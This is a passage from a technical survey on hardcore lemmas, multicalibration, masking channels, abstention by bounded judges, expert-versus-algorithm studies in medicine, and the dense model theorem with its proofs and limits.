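Within each piece, the two weightings differ only by a constant factor, so they define the same distribution there. But the factor is 1/0.9 on A and 2 on B, so the older weighting gives too little weight to B, where g is hardest to predict. Dividing the older weights by 0.9, so that the largest equals 1, would raise the density only to 0.342.

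When h is calibrated, the older weighting has density E[2h(1 − h)]. This lies between E[min(h, 1 − h)] and twice that, so calibration alone may improve the older weighting's density. The improvement is small if most predictions are 1/2 or close to 0 or 1. For example, if h is 1/2 on 40 per cent of the inputs and 0.05 on the rest, the older weighting has density 0.257 and the new one has density 0.46.

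Calibration, multiaccuracy and weighted multiaccuracy together do not guarantee a hardcore set in every piece. The earlier example of 400 people, half of them in a group S, shows this. The predictor there was calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. Its predictions are 0.3 and 0.7, so max(h, 1 − h) is 0.7 for everyone and weighted multiaccuracy holds too. Under the new weighting, the test for S has accuracy exactly 1/2 over the whole population, but 0.74 among the people with prediction 0.3 and 0.26 among those with prediction 0.7. The strengthened lemma needs multicalibration because it requires accuracy close to 1/2 on each piece.

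### Hardness as the least noise that hides a function

In the previous section, we turned a hardcore weighting into noise by flipping each label with probability (1 − w)/2. In a November 2026 paper, Gopalan and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. They define a masking channel as a rule that changes labels at random, with probabilities that may depend on the input, so that F cannot distinguish the resulting labels from uniformly random ones. The channel's fidelity measures how much it preserves the original labels. One such measure is the probability that a label stays the same, which is 0.76 for the channel we built in the 1,000-input example.

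The paper's main theorem matches each measure of fidelity with a loss, which measures how badly a function predicts the labels. The highest fidelity of any masking channel equals the lowest loss of any linear combination of tests, plus a small penalty for large coefficients. Hardness therefore equals the least noise that hides g, provided we measure the noise in the way that matches the loss.

For two labels and hardcore weightings, the matching loss is the hinge loss from machine learning. Write labels as y = 1 or −1, and let c(x) = Σ λᵢfᵢ(x) be a linear combination of tests. The hinge loss of c on x is max(0, 1 − c(x)y). It is zero when c(x) has the same sign as the label and is at least 1 in size, and it grows steadily as c(x) moves in the wrong direction. The theorem says that the largest density E[w] of a weighting that satisfies |E[w(x)f(x)y]| ≤ ε for every f in F equals the smallest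 value of

E[max(0, 1 − c(x)y)] + ε Σ |λᵢ|.

One direction has a short proof. For any such weighting w and any combination c,

E[w] = E[w(1 − cy)] + E[wcy] ≤ E[max(0, 1 − cy)] + ε Σ |λᵢ|.

The first term is at most the hinge loss because w lies between 0 and 1, and the condition on w bounds the second term. So every combination of tests gives an upper limit on the density of a hardcore weighting. By the theorem, the smallest of these limits equals the maximum density. This equality follows from Fenchel duality, a generalization of the min-max theorem.

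In the 1,000-input example, let c be the test that equals 1 on A and 0 on B. The hinge loss is 0 on the 540 inputs in A with label 1, 2 on the other 60 inputs in A, and 1 on the 400 inputs in B. Its average is (2 × 60 + 400)/1,000 = 0.52. Therefore, apart from the small terms in ε, no hardcore weighting can have density above 0.52, and the weighting w attains this bound.

### Where the factor of two comes from

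We can also use the theorem to see why δ-hardness gives density 2δ. Suppose some combination c has hinge loss below 2δ. We clip its values to the interval from −1 to 1, draw a threshold t uniformly from that interval, and answer 1 if c(x) is above t and −1 otherwise. The chance of a wrong answer is half the distance between the clipped value and the true label, which is at most half the hinge loss. The average error is therefore below δ, and some fixed threshold does at least as well. So if g is δ-hard for threshold rules of this kind, no combination can have hinge loss below 2δ, and the theorem gives a weighting of density at least 2δ.

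Holenstein's proof uses the same rounding, answering 1 with a probability that rises steadily with the vote. Nisan's majority vote always uses the threshold 0. When it is wrong, the hinge loss is at least 1, so its error is at most the hinge loss but can exceed half of it. With this fixed threshold, δ-hardness guarantees only density δ.

### More than two labels

With k possible labels, we can generalize a hardcore weighting in several ways that are no longer equivalent. Suppose there are three labels but only the first two ever occur, and tests in F cannot distinguish them from fair coin flips. Every test is wrong about half the time, so g is about 1/2-hard. But no weighting of the inputs can make the three labels look equally likely, because the third label never occurs. A masking channel can make them look equally likely by changing each label to the third with probability 1/3 and keeping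 it with probability 2/3.

Gopalan and colleagues work out what δ-hardness guarantees in each case, again leaving out small errors.

| Object | Guarantee for two labels | Guarantee for k ≥ 3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting on which all labels look equally likely | Density 2δ | None |
| Noise after which all labels look equally likely | Labels survive with probability 1/2 + δ | Labels survive with probability 4δ/k |
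| Different labels that F cannot tell from the real ones | Differ on 2δ of inputs | Differ on kδ/(k − 1) of inputs |

The three-label example attains the bound 4δ/k exactly, since 4 × (1/2)/3 = 2/3. The guarantee is useful only when δ is above 1/4, because replacing every label with a random one already leaves each one unchanged with probability 1/k.

The last row concerns new labels that resemble the real labels rather than random ones. With two labels, we can get them by flipping every label in a hardcore set of density 2δ, because F cannot predict the labels there before or after the flip. For large k, the guarantee falls to about δ, so the factor of two is special to two labels.

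### One channel for many losses

Gopalan and colleagues show that a single predictor gives nearly optimal channels for a family of losses, which correspond to different measures of fidelity. The predictor assigns a probability to each of the k labels and must satisfy suitable forms of calibration and weighted multiaccuracy. Its complexity is O(log(k)/ε²) times that of the functions in F and of those used to turn its predictions into decisions and channels. The result is a counterpart to work on omnipredictors, whose output we can convert into a good decision for any of many losses.

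The same channel is nearly optimal for every measure of fidelity that depends only on the probability that a label survives and never falls as that probability rises. Two such measures are the probability itself and its logarithm. Among the inputs that receive a given prediction, the channel moves probability from labels predicted with probability above 1/k to labels predicted with probability below 1/k, until all k labels are equally likely. For example, suppose four labels have predicted probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The channel changes the first label to the third with probability 0.2 and to the fourth with probability 0.3, and leaves every other label alone.

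"Nearly optimal" involves a change of class, as in the hardcore lemma. The channel gives an approximate lower bound on the loss of every function in F, but the function that comes close to this bound may be more complex than those in F, by the same factor as the predictor. With two labels, the construction gives the noise corresponding to |g − h| / max(h, 1 − h). In the 1,000-input example, this is the noise we used in the previous section.

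## What a bounded judge can know inside a hardcore set

We can also read the hardcore lemma as a limit on judgement. Suppose a judge, such as a clerk with a checklist or a program of limited size, answers 0 or 1 on each input x by running some test in F. On a hardcore set, the judge's answers agree with g on at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of the inputs. If F contains the opposite of each of its tests, the answers also agree with g on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε, because otherwise the reversed answers would agree on more than 1/2 + ε.

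### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers one target, one class of judges and one distribution, here the uniform distribution on the hardcore set. In piece B of the 1,000-input example, no judge limited to F can predict g, but such a judge can tell without error whether x is in B. A larger circuit may compute g on all of B. A judge who always answers 1 is right on 200 of the 400 inputs in B, and would never be wrong if only those 200 came up.

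Despite the guarantee, a judge can be confident on hardcore inputs. In piece A, where 90 per cent of the labels are 1, a sensible judge answers 1 with 90 per cent confidence. It gives the same answer with the same confidence on the 120 hardcore inputs in A, but is right on only 60 of them.

Nor does confidence help to sort good verdicts from bad ones inside the set. Suppose the judge marks some verdicts as certain. Let p be the share of the hardcore set with marked verdicts, and r the share where the verdict is both marked and right. Now take two tests that repeat the judge's verdict wherever it is marked. Elsewhere, one always answers 1 and the other always answers 0. Exactly one of them is right on each unmarked input, so their accuracies add up to 2r + (1 − p). If both tests are in F, this sum is at most 1 + 2ε, and therefore

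r ≤ p/2 + ε.

So at most a fraction 1/2 + ε/p of the marked verdicts are right. For example, if ε = 0.01 and the judge marks its verdicts on a fifth of the set as certain (p = 1/5), at most 55 per cent of those verdicts are right.

### Can the judge recognize the set?

A judge who knew which inputs were hardcore could at least decline to answer them. To see whether this is possible, take a piece P of a multicalibrated partition, with average v and balance b. Consider any subset of P in which half the labels are 1, and let d be the share of P that it covers. The test that equals 1 on this subset and 0 elsewhere has advantage

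|(d/2)(1 − v) − (d/2)v| = d(1/2 − b).

The hardcore set in P has d = 2b, so a test for membership in it would have advantage b(1 − 2b). On A this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Counting gives the same figure. Among 120 typical inputs from A, 108 have label 1, but among the 120 in the hardcore set only 60 do, and the difference of 48 is 8 per cent of the 600 inputs in A. Multicalibration with an error below 0.08 therefore rules out such a test. With ε = 0.01, any evenly split subset of A that a test in F can recognize contains at most 0.01/0.4 = 2.5 per cent of A, or 15 inputs.

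On B the advantage is zero, so multicalibration does not prevent a judge from recognizing the hardcore set there. That set is all of B, so a judge who can recognize B can recognize it.

The advantage b(1 − 2b) is largest at b = 1/4, where it is 0.125, and it approaches zero as b approaches 0 or 1/2. If b is close to 1/2, the hardcore set is almost the whole piece, so recognizing the piece is nearly enough to recognize the set. If b is about ε or smaller, multicalibration no longer rules out recognizing the set, but the lemma's bound on accuracy is vacuous or nearly so.

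A test cannot recognise the hardcore set even approximately. As noted earlier, the shares of the two labels that a test selects on P differ by at most ε/(b(1 − b)). Half of the hardcore set has the rarer label, and the remaining inputs in P all have the more common one. The share of the hardcore set that a test selects therefore differs from the share it selects of the remaining inputs by at most about half of that bound. On A with ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.056, so a test that selects 20 per cent of the remaining inputs selects at most about 26 per cent of the hardcore ones.

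The judge can know the piece and its overall rate, but cannot pick out the hardcore set inside an unbalanced piece. It may need help finding the piece, because that can take several calls to F. The rate comes from counting past labels.

If the judge could recognize the hardcore inputs in A, it would know to trust its answers on the 480 ordinary inputs, but its answers would be no more accurate overall. It would be right on all 480 ordinary inputs and half of the 120 hardcore ones, for a total of 540 out of 600, the same as if it always answered 1.

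### When a stronger party chooses the inputs

Suppose a second party can compute g and decides which inputs reach the judge, but must pass on at least a fraction d of the domain. If the party passes on everything, the best judge in F is right on 74 per cent of the 1,000 inputs. If it may withhold 480 inputs, it can pass on just the 520 in the hardcore set, and every judge in F is right on only about 50 per cent of them. For d between 0.52 and 1, the party adds inputs from A with label 1 to the hardcore set, and the best accuracy is 1 − 0.26/d. At d = 0.8, this is 67.5 per cent.

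The party could make one particular judge wrong more often. If a judge always answers 1, the party could show that judge only the 60 inputs in A with label 0, and every answer would be wrong. But a judge who always answers 0 would be right on all of those inputs. The hardcore set is hard for all the judges in F at once.

The judge could notice the selection from the mix of pieces, because A makes up 60 per cent of the domain but only 23 per cent of the hardcore set. The party can restore the usual mix by passing on only 80 inputs from B along with the 120 from A, but this means withholding 80 per cent of the domain. The selection is much harder to notice within A. With ε = 0.01, the average of any test on the hardcore inputs in A is within 0.045 of its average on all of A, so a single input reveals little, although a judge who could average a test over hundreds of inputs might detect a difference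 of that size. A judge who saw labels would detect the selection much sooner, because about 10 of 20 hardcore inputs from A have label 0, compared with about 2 of 20 typical inputs from A.

The party is powerful because it can compute things that F cannot. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove a version of this for doctors who choose when to follow a risk score. If doctors may choose in any way, then every score that differs from the true probabilities has a larger squared error than a constant prediction on some choice of patients. In the example, a doctor who follows the prediction 0.9 only on the 60 inputs in A with label 0 gets a squared error of 0.81, while the constant 0 has no error on those inputs.

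The result changes if the doctors' choices come from a bounded class, such as short decision trees that use the patient's file. Suppose the partition is multicalibrated with error α for that class and for its products with functions in F. If a doctor follows the score on a fraction p of a piece, then on those patients the squared error of the piece's average exceeds that of any function in F by at most 6α/p. With α = 0.001 and p = 0.1, the excess is at most 0.06.

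### Pooling several judges

The guarantee covers verdicts that a single test in F can compute. A majority vote among many judges is a larger computation, which may lie outside F. If each judge is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the hardcore set, which the guarantee allows, and their errors are independent, a vote of about 1/ε² judges is right far more often than any one of them. With ε = 0.01, a vote of 10,000 judges would be right on about 98 per cent of the inputs. The majority of 10,000 random bits, from the section on Impagliazzo's lemma, is an extreme case. A judge who reads one bit is right barely more than half the time, but a vote among 10,000 judges who each read a different bit is always right.

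Real judges may not make mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistakes, or if none does better than chance, the vote is no better than a single judge. Casacuberta Puig (2025), in *On Learning, Fairness, and Complexity*, notes that boosting typically combines about 1/ε² rules by a weighted vote. About 1/ε rules are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if they are combined in a more complex way than a vote.

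The classical hardcore lemma, in the version by Casacuberta and colleagues, assumes that g is δ-hard for combinations of O(1/(ε²δ²)) functions from F. A vote of that size is therefore wrong on at least a fraction δ of the domain. A judge who was right half the time on a hardcore set of density 2δ, and always right outside it, would have an error rate of exactly δ. So a vote of that size can beat chance inside the set only by making mistakes outside it. The strengthened lemma assumes nothing about how hard g is, so a vote could still compute g exactly.

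### Abstaining piece by piece

A judge who cannot recognize individual hardcore inputs can still abstain on a whole piece. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention. On a piece with balance b, giving the more common label incurs an average penalty of b per input, so the judge should abstain when b is above 0.2. In the example, the judge answers 1 on A and abstains on B.

| Strategy | Cost on A | Cost on B | Total |
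|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Abstain on B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Abstain on every hardcore input | 24 | 80 | 104 |

The last strategy requires the judge to recognize the 120 hardcore inputs in A, which no test in F can do. Without that ability, the judge does worse by 36 in this example.

Casacuberta Puig proves that abstaining by piece is nearly optimal for judges limited to F. Given a multicalibrated predictor, the judge looks only at the prediction and either gives the best answer for it or abstains, whichever has the lower expected loss. No rule that chooses an answer or abstains using only the value of a single function in F has a noticeably lower expected loss. The theorem holds for a broad family of loss functions, and the same predictor works for all of them.

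The predictions on which the judge abstains always form a single interval. The expected cost of each answer is linear in the prediction v, so the cost of the best answer, which is the minimum of these linear functions, is concave. The expected cost of abstaining is also linear, and a concave function can exceed a linear one only on a single interval. We can compute this interval from the costs alone. In the example it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If the cost of wrongly answering 1 rose from 1 to 5, the interval would run from 0.2 to 0.96, and the judge would abstain on A too.

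A rule that is optimal overall may still abstain far too often on some group of people. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) shows how to prevent this for any chosen collection of overlapping groups. It uses a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor to build classifiers that abstain optimally within each group as well as overall.

### Information from outside F

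The hardcore guarantee does not apply to a judge who uses information missing from x, or who reasons in a way that no test in F can reproduce. Alur and colleagues propose looking for such judges inside the pieces of a multicalibrated partition. On each piece, they measure the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the labels. For a test in F, this covariance equals its advantage against v_P, so it is at most α in absolute value. A larger covariance shows that the judge contributes something that no single test in F does.

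If the expert's verdicts have covariance C with the labels on a piece, a straight-line fit of the labels to those verdicts has a squared error at least 4C² − 2α lower than that of any function in F. Suppose an expert answers 1 on half of B and is right 70 per cent of the time. Then C is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1, and the fit lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

The method was applied to eight leading models for reading chest X-rays and a test set of 500 images. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. A majority vote of five radiologists supplied the correct answers, and three other radiologists served as the experts. Over the whole test set, the experts and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models classified the same 148 patients, nearly 30 per cent, as positive, so F could not distinguish between these patients, while the experts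 could to some extent.

| Judge, on the 148 patients | Positives identified | Negatives identified |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers, the two percentages add up to about 100. For the radiologists, they add up to between 112 and 127. The radiologists had no information beyond the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images differently. F was very small here, so a ninth model might have separated the same patients. Because other radiologists supplied the correct answers, some of the agreement may reflect shared habits of reading.

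A second experiment used a much larger class, all regression trees of depth up to 5 on 33 features extracted from photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle. People looked at the photographs and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A predictor multicalibrated for these trees was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best group of human judges. Yet human guesses correlated with the outcome on every piece that contained any test cases. People saw the whole photograph, so they may have used details not included in the 33 features.

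Emergency medicine is a clearer case of outside information, because doctors can examine the patient. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 patients who came to hospital with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. The paper treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or go home and return within 30 days. F was the class of regression trees of depth up to 3 that use the nine facts and the score. This produced seven pieces, and the physicians' decisions still carried information about the outcome within these pieces.

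Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the mean squared error on 724 test patients only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not statistically significant. The decisions were more useful when consulted selectively. One policy follows the physician on a single piece and, within each of the other pieces, makes the same decision for every patient. This automates 86 per cent of decisions. The policy admits 53.6 per cent of the patients who do not need admission, compared with 77.0 per cent for the physicians alone.

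The policy also identifies 97.4 per cent of the patients who need admission, compared with 99.7 per cent for the physicians and a minimum of 99 per cent in clinical guidelines. Alur and colleagues therefore caution that it may be unsuitable for real use. They also chose it from 2,187 possible policies based on their scores on the same 724 patients, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new patients.

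## The dense model theorem

Szemerédi's best-known theorem states that any set containing a fixed share of the integers up to N, say 1 per cent, contains arithmetic progressions of any given length once N is large enough. An arithmetic progression is a sequence with equal steps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. The theorem does not cover the primes, because their share of the integers up to N falls towards zero as N grows. Near 10¹⁰⁰, only about one number in 230 is prime. Stronger forms of the theorem let the share shrink slowly with N, but according to *On the Green-Tao theorem for sparse sets* (2026) they are still far from covering the primes for progressions of four or more terms.

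Green and Tao got around this in 2004 by placing the primes inside a larger set R that is also sparse but looks random. Roughly, R consists of the numbers with no small prime factors. For example, about one number in 41 up to 10¹⁰⁰ has no prime factor below 10¹⁰, and about 18 per cent of those are prime. The dense model theorem then replaces the primes with a set, or a weighting, that covers about 18 per cent of all the integers and passes the same tests.

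### How a model transfers the theorem

Let p(x) be 41 if x is prime and 0 otherwise. With this scaling, p has average 0.18, so we can compare the primes with a dense weighting. The theorem gives a function m with the same average as p and values between 0 and 1, such that |E[f(x)(p(x) − m(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in F.

For three-term progressions, write T(a, b, c) for the average of a(x)b(x + d)c(x + 2d) over all starting points x and steps d. Replacing p by m one position at a time gives

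T(p, p, p) − T(m, m, m) = T(p − m, p, p) + T(m, p − m, p) + T(m, m, p − m).

Each term on the right is the average of p − m times some test. In the first term, the test is f(x), the average of p(x + d)p(x + 2d) over d. If F contains the tests for all three terms, T(p, p, p) and T(m, m, m) differ by at most 3ε. Since m is dense, T(m, m, m) is at least some constant c by Szemerédi's theorem, where c depends only on the density. If ε is below c/3, then T(p, p, p) is positive. Steps of length 0 contribute almost nothing to it, so there must be progressions of primes with nonzero steps. The same argument works for longer progressions, with one term for each position.

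This sketch leaves out two difficulties. The set R contains no even numbers, so the test "is x even?" distinguishes it from the integers. Green and Tao therefore kept only numbers with a fixed remainder modulo a product of small primes, and renumbered them. The values of p also grow with N, so they had to show that R is random enough to keep the tests bounded. *Narrower arithmetic progressions in the primes* (2026) uses the same method to transfer a version of Szemerédi's theorem, and shows that any set containing a fixed share of the primes up to X has four-term progressions with steps not much larger than (log X)⁸.

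### From exponential to polynomial cost

In general, let R be a subset of a finite domain X, and let D be a subset of R containing a fraction δ of its elements. Suppose every test in a class F′ has nearly the same average over R as over X. Then there is a weighting M of density about δ in X such that the averages of any test in F over D and over M differ by at most ε. F′ has to be richer than F, and the difference allowed between the averages over R and X has to be smaller than ε. The proofs differ mainly in how much richer F′ has to be and how much smaller this difference has to be.

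| Proof | What R must fool | Error allowed for R | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Ziegler | Products of tests | Exponentially small in a power of 1/ε and 1/δ | Explicit, exponential complexity |
| Gowers; Reingold and colleagues | Weighted votes of tests | Of order εδ | Not explicit |
| Trevisan and colleagues | Functions of polynomial complexity relative to F | Of order εδ | Explicit, polynomial complexity |

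Green and Tao proved the theorem for the tests they needed, and Tao and Ziegler extended it to any finite domain and any bounded tests. Both proofs use the splitting method mentioned with the regularity lemma. This method requires the error of R to be exponentially small, which is not a problem in number theory because ε and δ stay fixed while N grows and the errors of R tend to zero. Number theorists still use this version, for example in *Polynomial patterns in the primes* (2016) and *Polynomial configurations in dense subsets of the prime lattice* (2025).

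Complexity theory needs a smaller loss. Reingold and colleagues noticed that, for tests that answer only 0 or 1, Tao and Ziegler's argument also works with a polynomial error. But R must then fool arbitrary combinations of k tests, and computing such a combination may need a circuit of size exponential in k. In their own proof, which Gowers found independently, R only has to fool weighted votes of the k tests, and the circuits for these grow in proportion to k.

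Trevisan and colleagues then used the regularity lemma to make the model explicit, applying it on R with the indicator of D as the target. The simulator h combines a small number of tests, so we can evaluate it on all of X, not only on R. If R fools functions as complex as h, the average of h over X is close to its average over R, which is about δ. The same holds for the product of h and any test in F. So h, extended to X, is a weighting of density about δ that looks like D to the tests in F.

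### Passing for dense

The theorem needs less than a pseudorandom set R. Suppose S really does make up a fraction δ of X. Then the average of any test over X is at least δ times its average over S, because S alone contributes that much. If some test accepts all of S but only a tenth of X, for instance, S cannot have density above 0.1. We call S (F, ε, δ)-pseudodense if no test in F reveals such a shortage by more than ε:

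δE_S[f] ≤ E_X[f] + ε for every f in F,

where E_S and E_X are averages over S and X. A set D that contains a fraction δ of a pseudorandom set R is always pseudodense:

- δE_D[f] ≤ E_R[f], because D is a fraction δ of R and f is never negative.
- E_R[f] ≤ E_X[f] + ε, because R fools f.

The computational version of the theorem assumes pseudodensity. In the form given by Impagliazzo and McGuire (2020) in *Comparing computational entropies below majority*, if S is pseudodense with error εδ for majority votes of O(log(1/δ)/ε²) tests from F, then some weighting of density δ is indistinguishable from S by F, with error ε.

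We can also construct a pseudorandom distribution from a model. If M has density δ, drawing a uniform element of X is the same as drawing from M with probability δ and from some other distribution the rest of the time. If we draw from S instead of M, no test in F distinguishes the resulting distribution from uniform, and S has density δ in it. So having a dense model, being dense in a pseudorandom distribution and being pseudodense are equivalent, up to the change of test class.

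The error εδ in the assumption is the largest possible, up to a constant factor. Suppose X has 1,000 elements, δ is 0.4 and S has 360 elements. Then S is pseudodense with error 0.04 for every test. But a model of density 0.4 has total weight 400, of which at most 360 can lie in S. The test for membership in S therefore has average 1 on S and at most 0.9 on the model. So an error of 0.04 in the assumption forces an error of at least 0.04/δ = 0.1 in the conclusion.

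### The proof by the min-max theorem

Reingold and colleagues adapted Nisan's proof of the hardcore lemma. Assume that F contains 1 − f whenever it contains f, and suppose S has no model of density δ. Then for every weighting M of density δ, some test's average over S exceeds its average over M by at least ε. By the min-max theorem, a single mixture of tests, f̄, achieves this gap for every M.

We now choose the M that makes this hardest, the fraction δ of X on which f̄ is largest. Since the averages of f̄ over S and M differ by at least ε, there is a threshold t for which

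Pr_S[f̄ ≥ t] ≥ q + ε/2, where q = Pr_M[f̄ ≥ t − ε/2].

This makes q less than 1, so f̄ is below t − ε/2 somewhere in M. It must then be below t − ε/2 everywhere outside M, because M contains the largest values. Hence f̄ reaches t − ε/2 on exactly a fraction δq of X, and

δ Pr_S[f̄ ≥ t] ≥ δq + δε/2 = Pr_X[f̄ ≥ t − ε/2] + δε/2.

So the test that compares f̄ with a threshold shows that S is not pseudodense. Because there is a gap between the two thresholds, we can replace f̄ with the average of O(log(1/(εδ))/ε²) tests drawn from the mixture, and the comparison becomes a vote among these tests.

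The same proof explains the exponential loss in the older theorem. The short exposition *New Proofs of the Green-Tao-Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) replaces the threshold with a polynomial in f̄. A power of f̄ is an average of products of tests, so at least one product must account for part of the difference. But a polynomial that approximates a steep step has very large coefficients, so the part that a single product accounts for may be exponentially small.

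Some classes already contain the products of their tests. For example, if the inputs are pairs of vertices and the tests are cuts, the product of two cuts is another cut. The theorem then implies that a sparse graph containing a constant fraction of the edges of a sufficiently pseudorandom graph has a dense model in which every cut contains nearly the same share of the edges as in the original graph. Reingold and colleagues apply Szemerédi's regularity lemma to the model and recover a regularity lemma for such sparse graphs, for which the usual lemma is nearly trivial.

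### A model for every piece

The proof from multicalibration uses a trick that Impagliazzo introduced to derive the dense model theorem from the hardcore lemma. Let S be any subset of X, and let V be a copy of X. We tag each element of S with 1 and each element of V with 0, so that the two sets are disjoint. We draw from S half the time and from V half the time, so S has as much influence as V even if it is tiny. The target g is the tag, which the tests don't receive as input. A predictor for g therefore estimates the probability that a given input came from S rather than V.

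Casacuberta and colleagues apply the multicalibration theorem to this target. The circuit that finds the pieces is built from tests, so it ignores the tag too, and each piece P is a region of X. Let s_P be the share of S that lies in P and r_P the share of X. Then v_P = s_P/(s_P + r_P). On every large piece, as with hardcore sets, the inputs with label 1 look like the inputs with label 0, so the average of any test over the part of S in P is within ε/(v_P(1 − v_P)) of its average over all of P. P is therefore a model for the part of S inside it. This is their strengthened dense model theorem, which assumes nothing about S.

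To recover the original theorem, we assume that S is pseudodense and join the local models by choosing a piece P with probability s_P and then drawing a uniformly random element of P. Each element of P has probability s_P/(r_P|X|), so the density of the joined model is the smallest ratio r_P/s_P. Applying pseudodensity to the test for membership in P gives δs_P ≤ r_P, up to the allowed error, so every ratio is at least about δ. Pseudodensity must therefore hold for tests complex enough to decide whether x is in P.

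Joining hardcore distributions in this way lost density, but the same step does not lose density here, because a piece with a ratio well below δ would be a test showing that S is not pseudodense.

For the error of the joined model, we multiply the error on P by s_P, which gives

ε(s_P + r_P)(1 + s_P/r_P) ≤ ε(s_P + r_P)(1 + 1/δ).

The shares s_P and the shares r_P each add up to 1, so the total is at most 2ε(1 + 1/δ) ≤ 4ε/δ. If the pseudodensity condition holds only up to an error ε₀, some ratios may fall below δ. We then cap the weight of those pieces at r_P/δ and move the excess to other pieces. The excess totals at most ε₀/δ, because the union of the capped pieces is also a test. Pieces too small for the multicalibration theorem add a further error, which we can make negligible.

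### A case with two pieces

Suppose X has a million inputs, S has 1,000, and the partition has two pieces.

| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in X | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Inputs in S | 500 | 500 |
| Share of X, r_P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of S, s_P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average v_P | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| Ratio r_P/s_P | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The joined model chooses each piece half the time. Its most probable inputs are the 200,000 in piece 2, each with probability 0.5/200,000, or 1 in 400,000, so its density is 0.4. We can turn it into a set by taking all of piece 2 and 200,000 random inputs from piece 1. With a multicalibration error of 0.01, the local errors are 0.042 and 0.049, so the joined model has an error of at most 0.046. A set that covers a thousandth of the domain is therefore hard to distinguish from one that covers two fifths of it.

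No model can be much denser. For example, a set of 500,000 inputs has at most 200,000 (40 per cent) in piece 2, while S has half its inputs there, so the test for piece 2 has an advantage of at least 0.1. In general, a model of density d has a share of at most 0.2/d in piece 2. To keep this test's advantage at or below 0.01, that share must be at least 0.49, so d can be at most 0.2/0.49, or about 0.41.

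### Density and min-entropy

Cryptographers usually measure randomness by entropy instead of density. The min-entropy of a distribution is log(1/p), where p is the probability of its most likely outcome and the logarithm is base 2. A distribution on n-bit strings has density δ if no string has probability above 1/(δ2ⁿ), or equivalently if its min-entropy is at least n − log(1/δ). Halving the density lowers this bound by one bit. On 100-bit strings, a density of 0.4 corresponds to a min-entropy of 98.7 bits. The dense model theorem therefore implies that a pseudodense distribution looks like one whose min-entropy is only log(1/δ) bits below the maximum.

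Reingold and colleagues apply this to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that bounded tests cannot distinguish from a random one. Suppose an adversary restricts the seed to an eighth of its possible values. The output may no longer look random, but it has density 1/8 in the generator's original output distribution, which does. It is therefore indistinguishable from some distribution with min-entropy n − 3, whichever eighth the adversary chose. In general, a seed that is t bits short of full min-entropy gives an output that seems t bits short, as long as 2⁻ᵗ is well above the error with which the generator fools the tests. If 2⁻ᵗ is smaller than that error, the output might be constant.

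### Sampling a stand-in

Trevisan and colleagues show that a distribution of high min-entropy has a stand-in that a moderately sized circuit can sample, even when no circuit of reasonable size can sample the distribution itself. Let D be a distribution on n-bit strings with min-entropy at least n − k, and let F contain the circuits of size s.

1. Define g(x) = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏD(x). This lies between 0 and 1 because no string has probability above 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ, and its average is 2⁻ᵏ.
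2. Apply the regularity lemma to g with error ε/2ᵏ, using the version that gives the simulator h the same average as g.
3. Let M(x) = 2ᵏ⁻ⁿh(x). The probabilities add up to 1, and M has min-entropy at least n − k because h is at most 1.

For any test f, the averages over D and M differ by 2ᵏ|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]|, which is at most ε. To sample from M, we draw a uniformly random string x, accept it with probability h(x), and try again if we reject it. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. The sampler's size is s times a polynomial in 1/ε and 2ᵏ.

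Like the simulator, the sampler is larger than the circuits it fools, and in general it has to be. For any size C that is not exponential in n, there is a function of size polynomial in C that outputs a nearly fair bit on every high-entropy distribution that circuits of size C can sample. Let D be uniform over the strings on which this function outputs 1, which are about half of all strings. The function always outputs 1 on D, so it distinguishes D from every stand-in that a circuit of size C can sample.

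### Tests that cannot count

Pseudodensity has to hold for votes among the tests in F, not just for the tests. For example, let S be a distribution on strings of 10,000 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.48. Even the half of all strings with the fewest ones has about 4,960 ones on average, so in any model of density 1/2, some bit is 1 with probability at least 0.496. A test that reads this bit has an advantage of at least 0.016, so S has no model of density 1/2 with error 0.01.

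A test that counts ones detects the problem. About 98 per cent of the strings drawn from S have fewer than 4,900 ones, compared with about 2 per cent of all strings, so S is far from pseudodense for tests that can count. The theorem's assumption therefore fails, and the example does not contradict the theorem. But suppose the tests can read single bits but cannot count well, as is the case for small circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, where each gate may take any number of inputs.

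Impagliazzo and McGuire prove that the theorem can fail for this class. With suitable lengths and biases, strings of slightly biased bits are pseudodense for these circuits, but they are not dense in any pseudorandom distribution and so have no dense model. The circuits can have size up to exponential in a power of 1/ε that depends on the number of layers. Their second construction is a distribution that is dense in a pseudorandom one but has no dense model. So either of the two steps from pseudodensity to a dense model can fail on its own. They also show that the first step fails when the tests are low-degree polynomials over a finite field.

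The theorem requires some ability to count. If it holds for a class F with an error that is not exponentially small, then a small circuit with a fixed number of layers and calls to F can approximate the majority of about 1/ε² bits. Tao and Ziegler's version avoids this requirement because it uses products, and a product of tests that output 0 or 1 is an AND. It therefore applies even to circuits that cannot count, but only if R fools them with exponentially small error.

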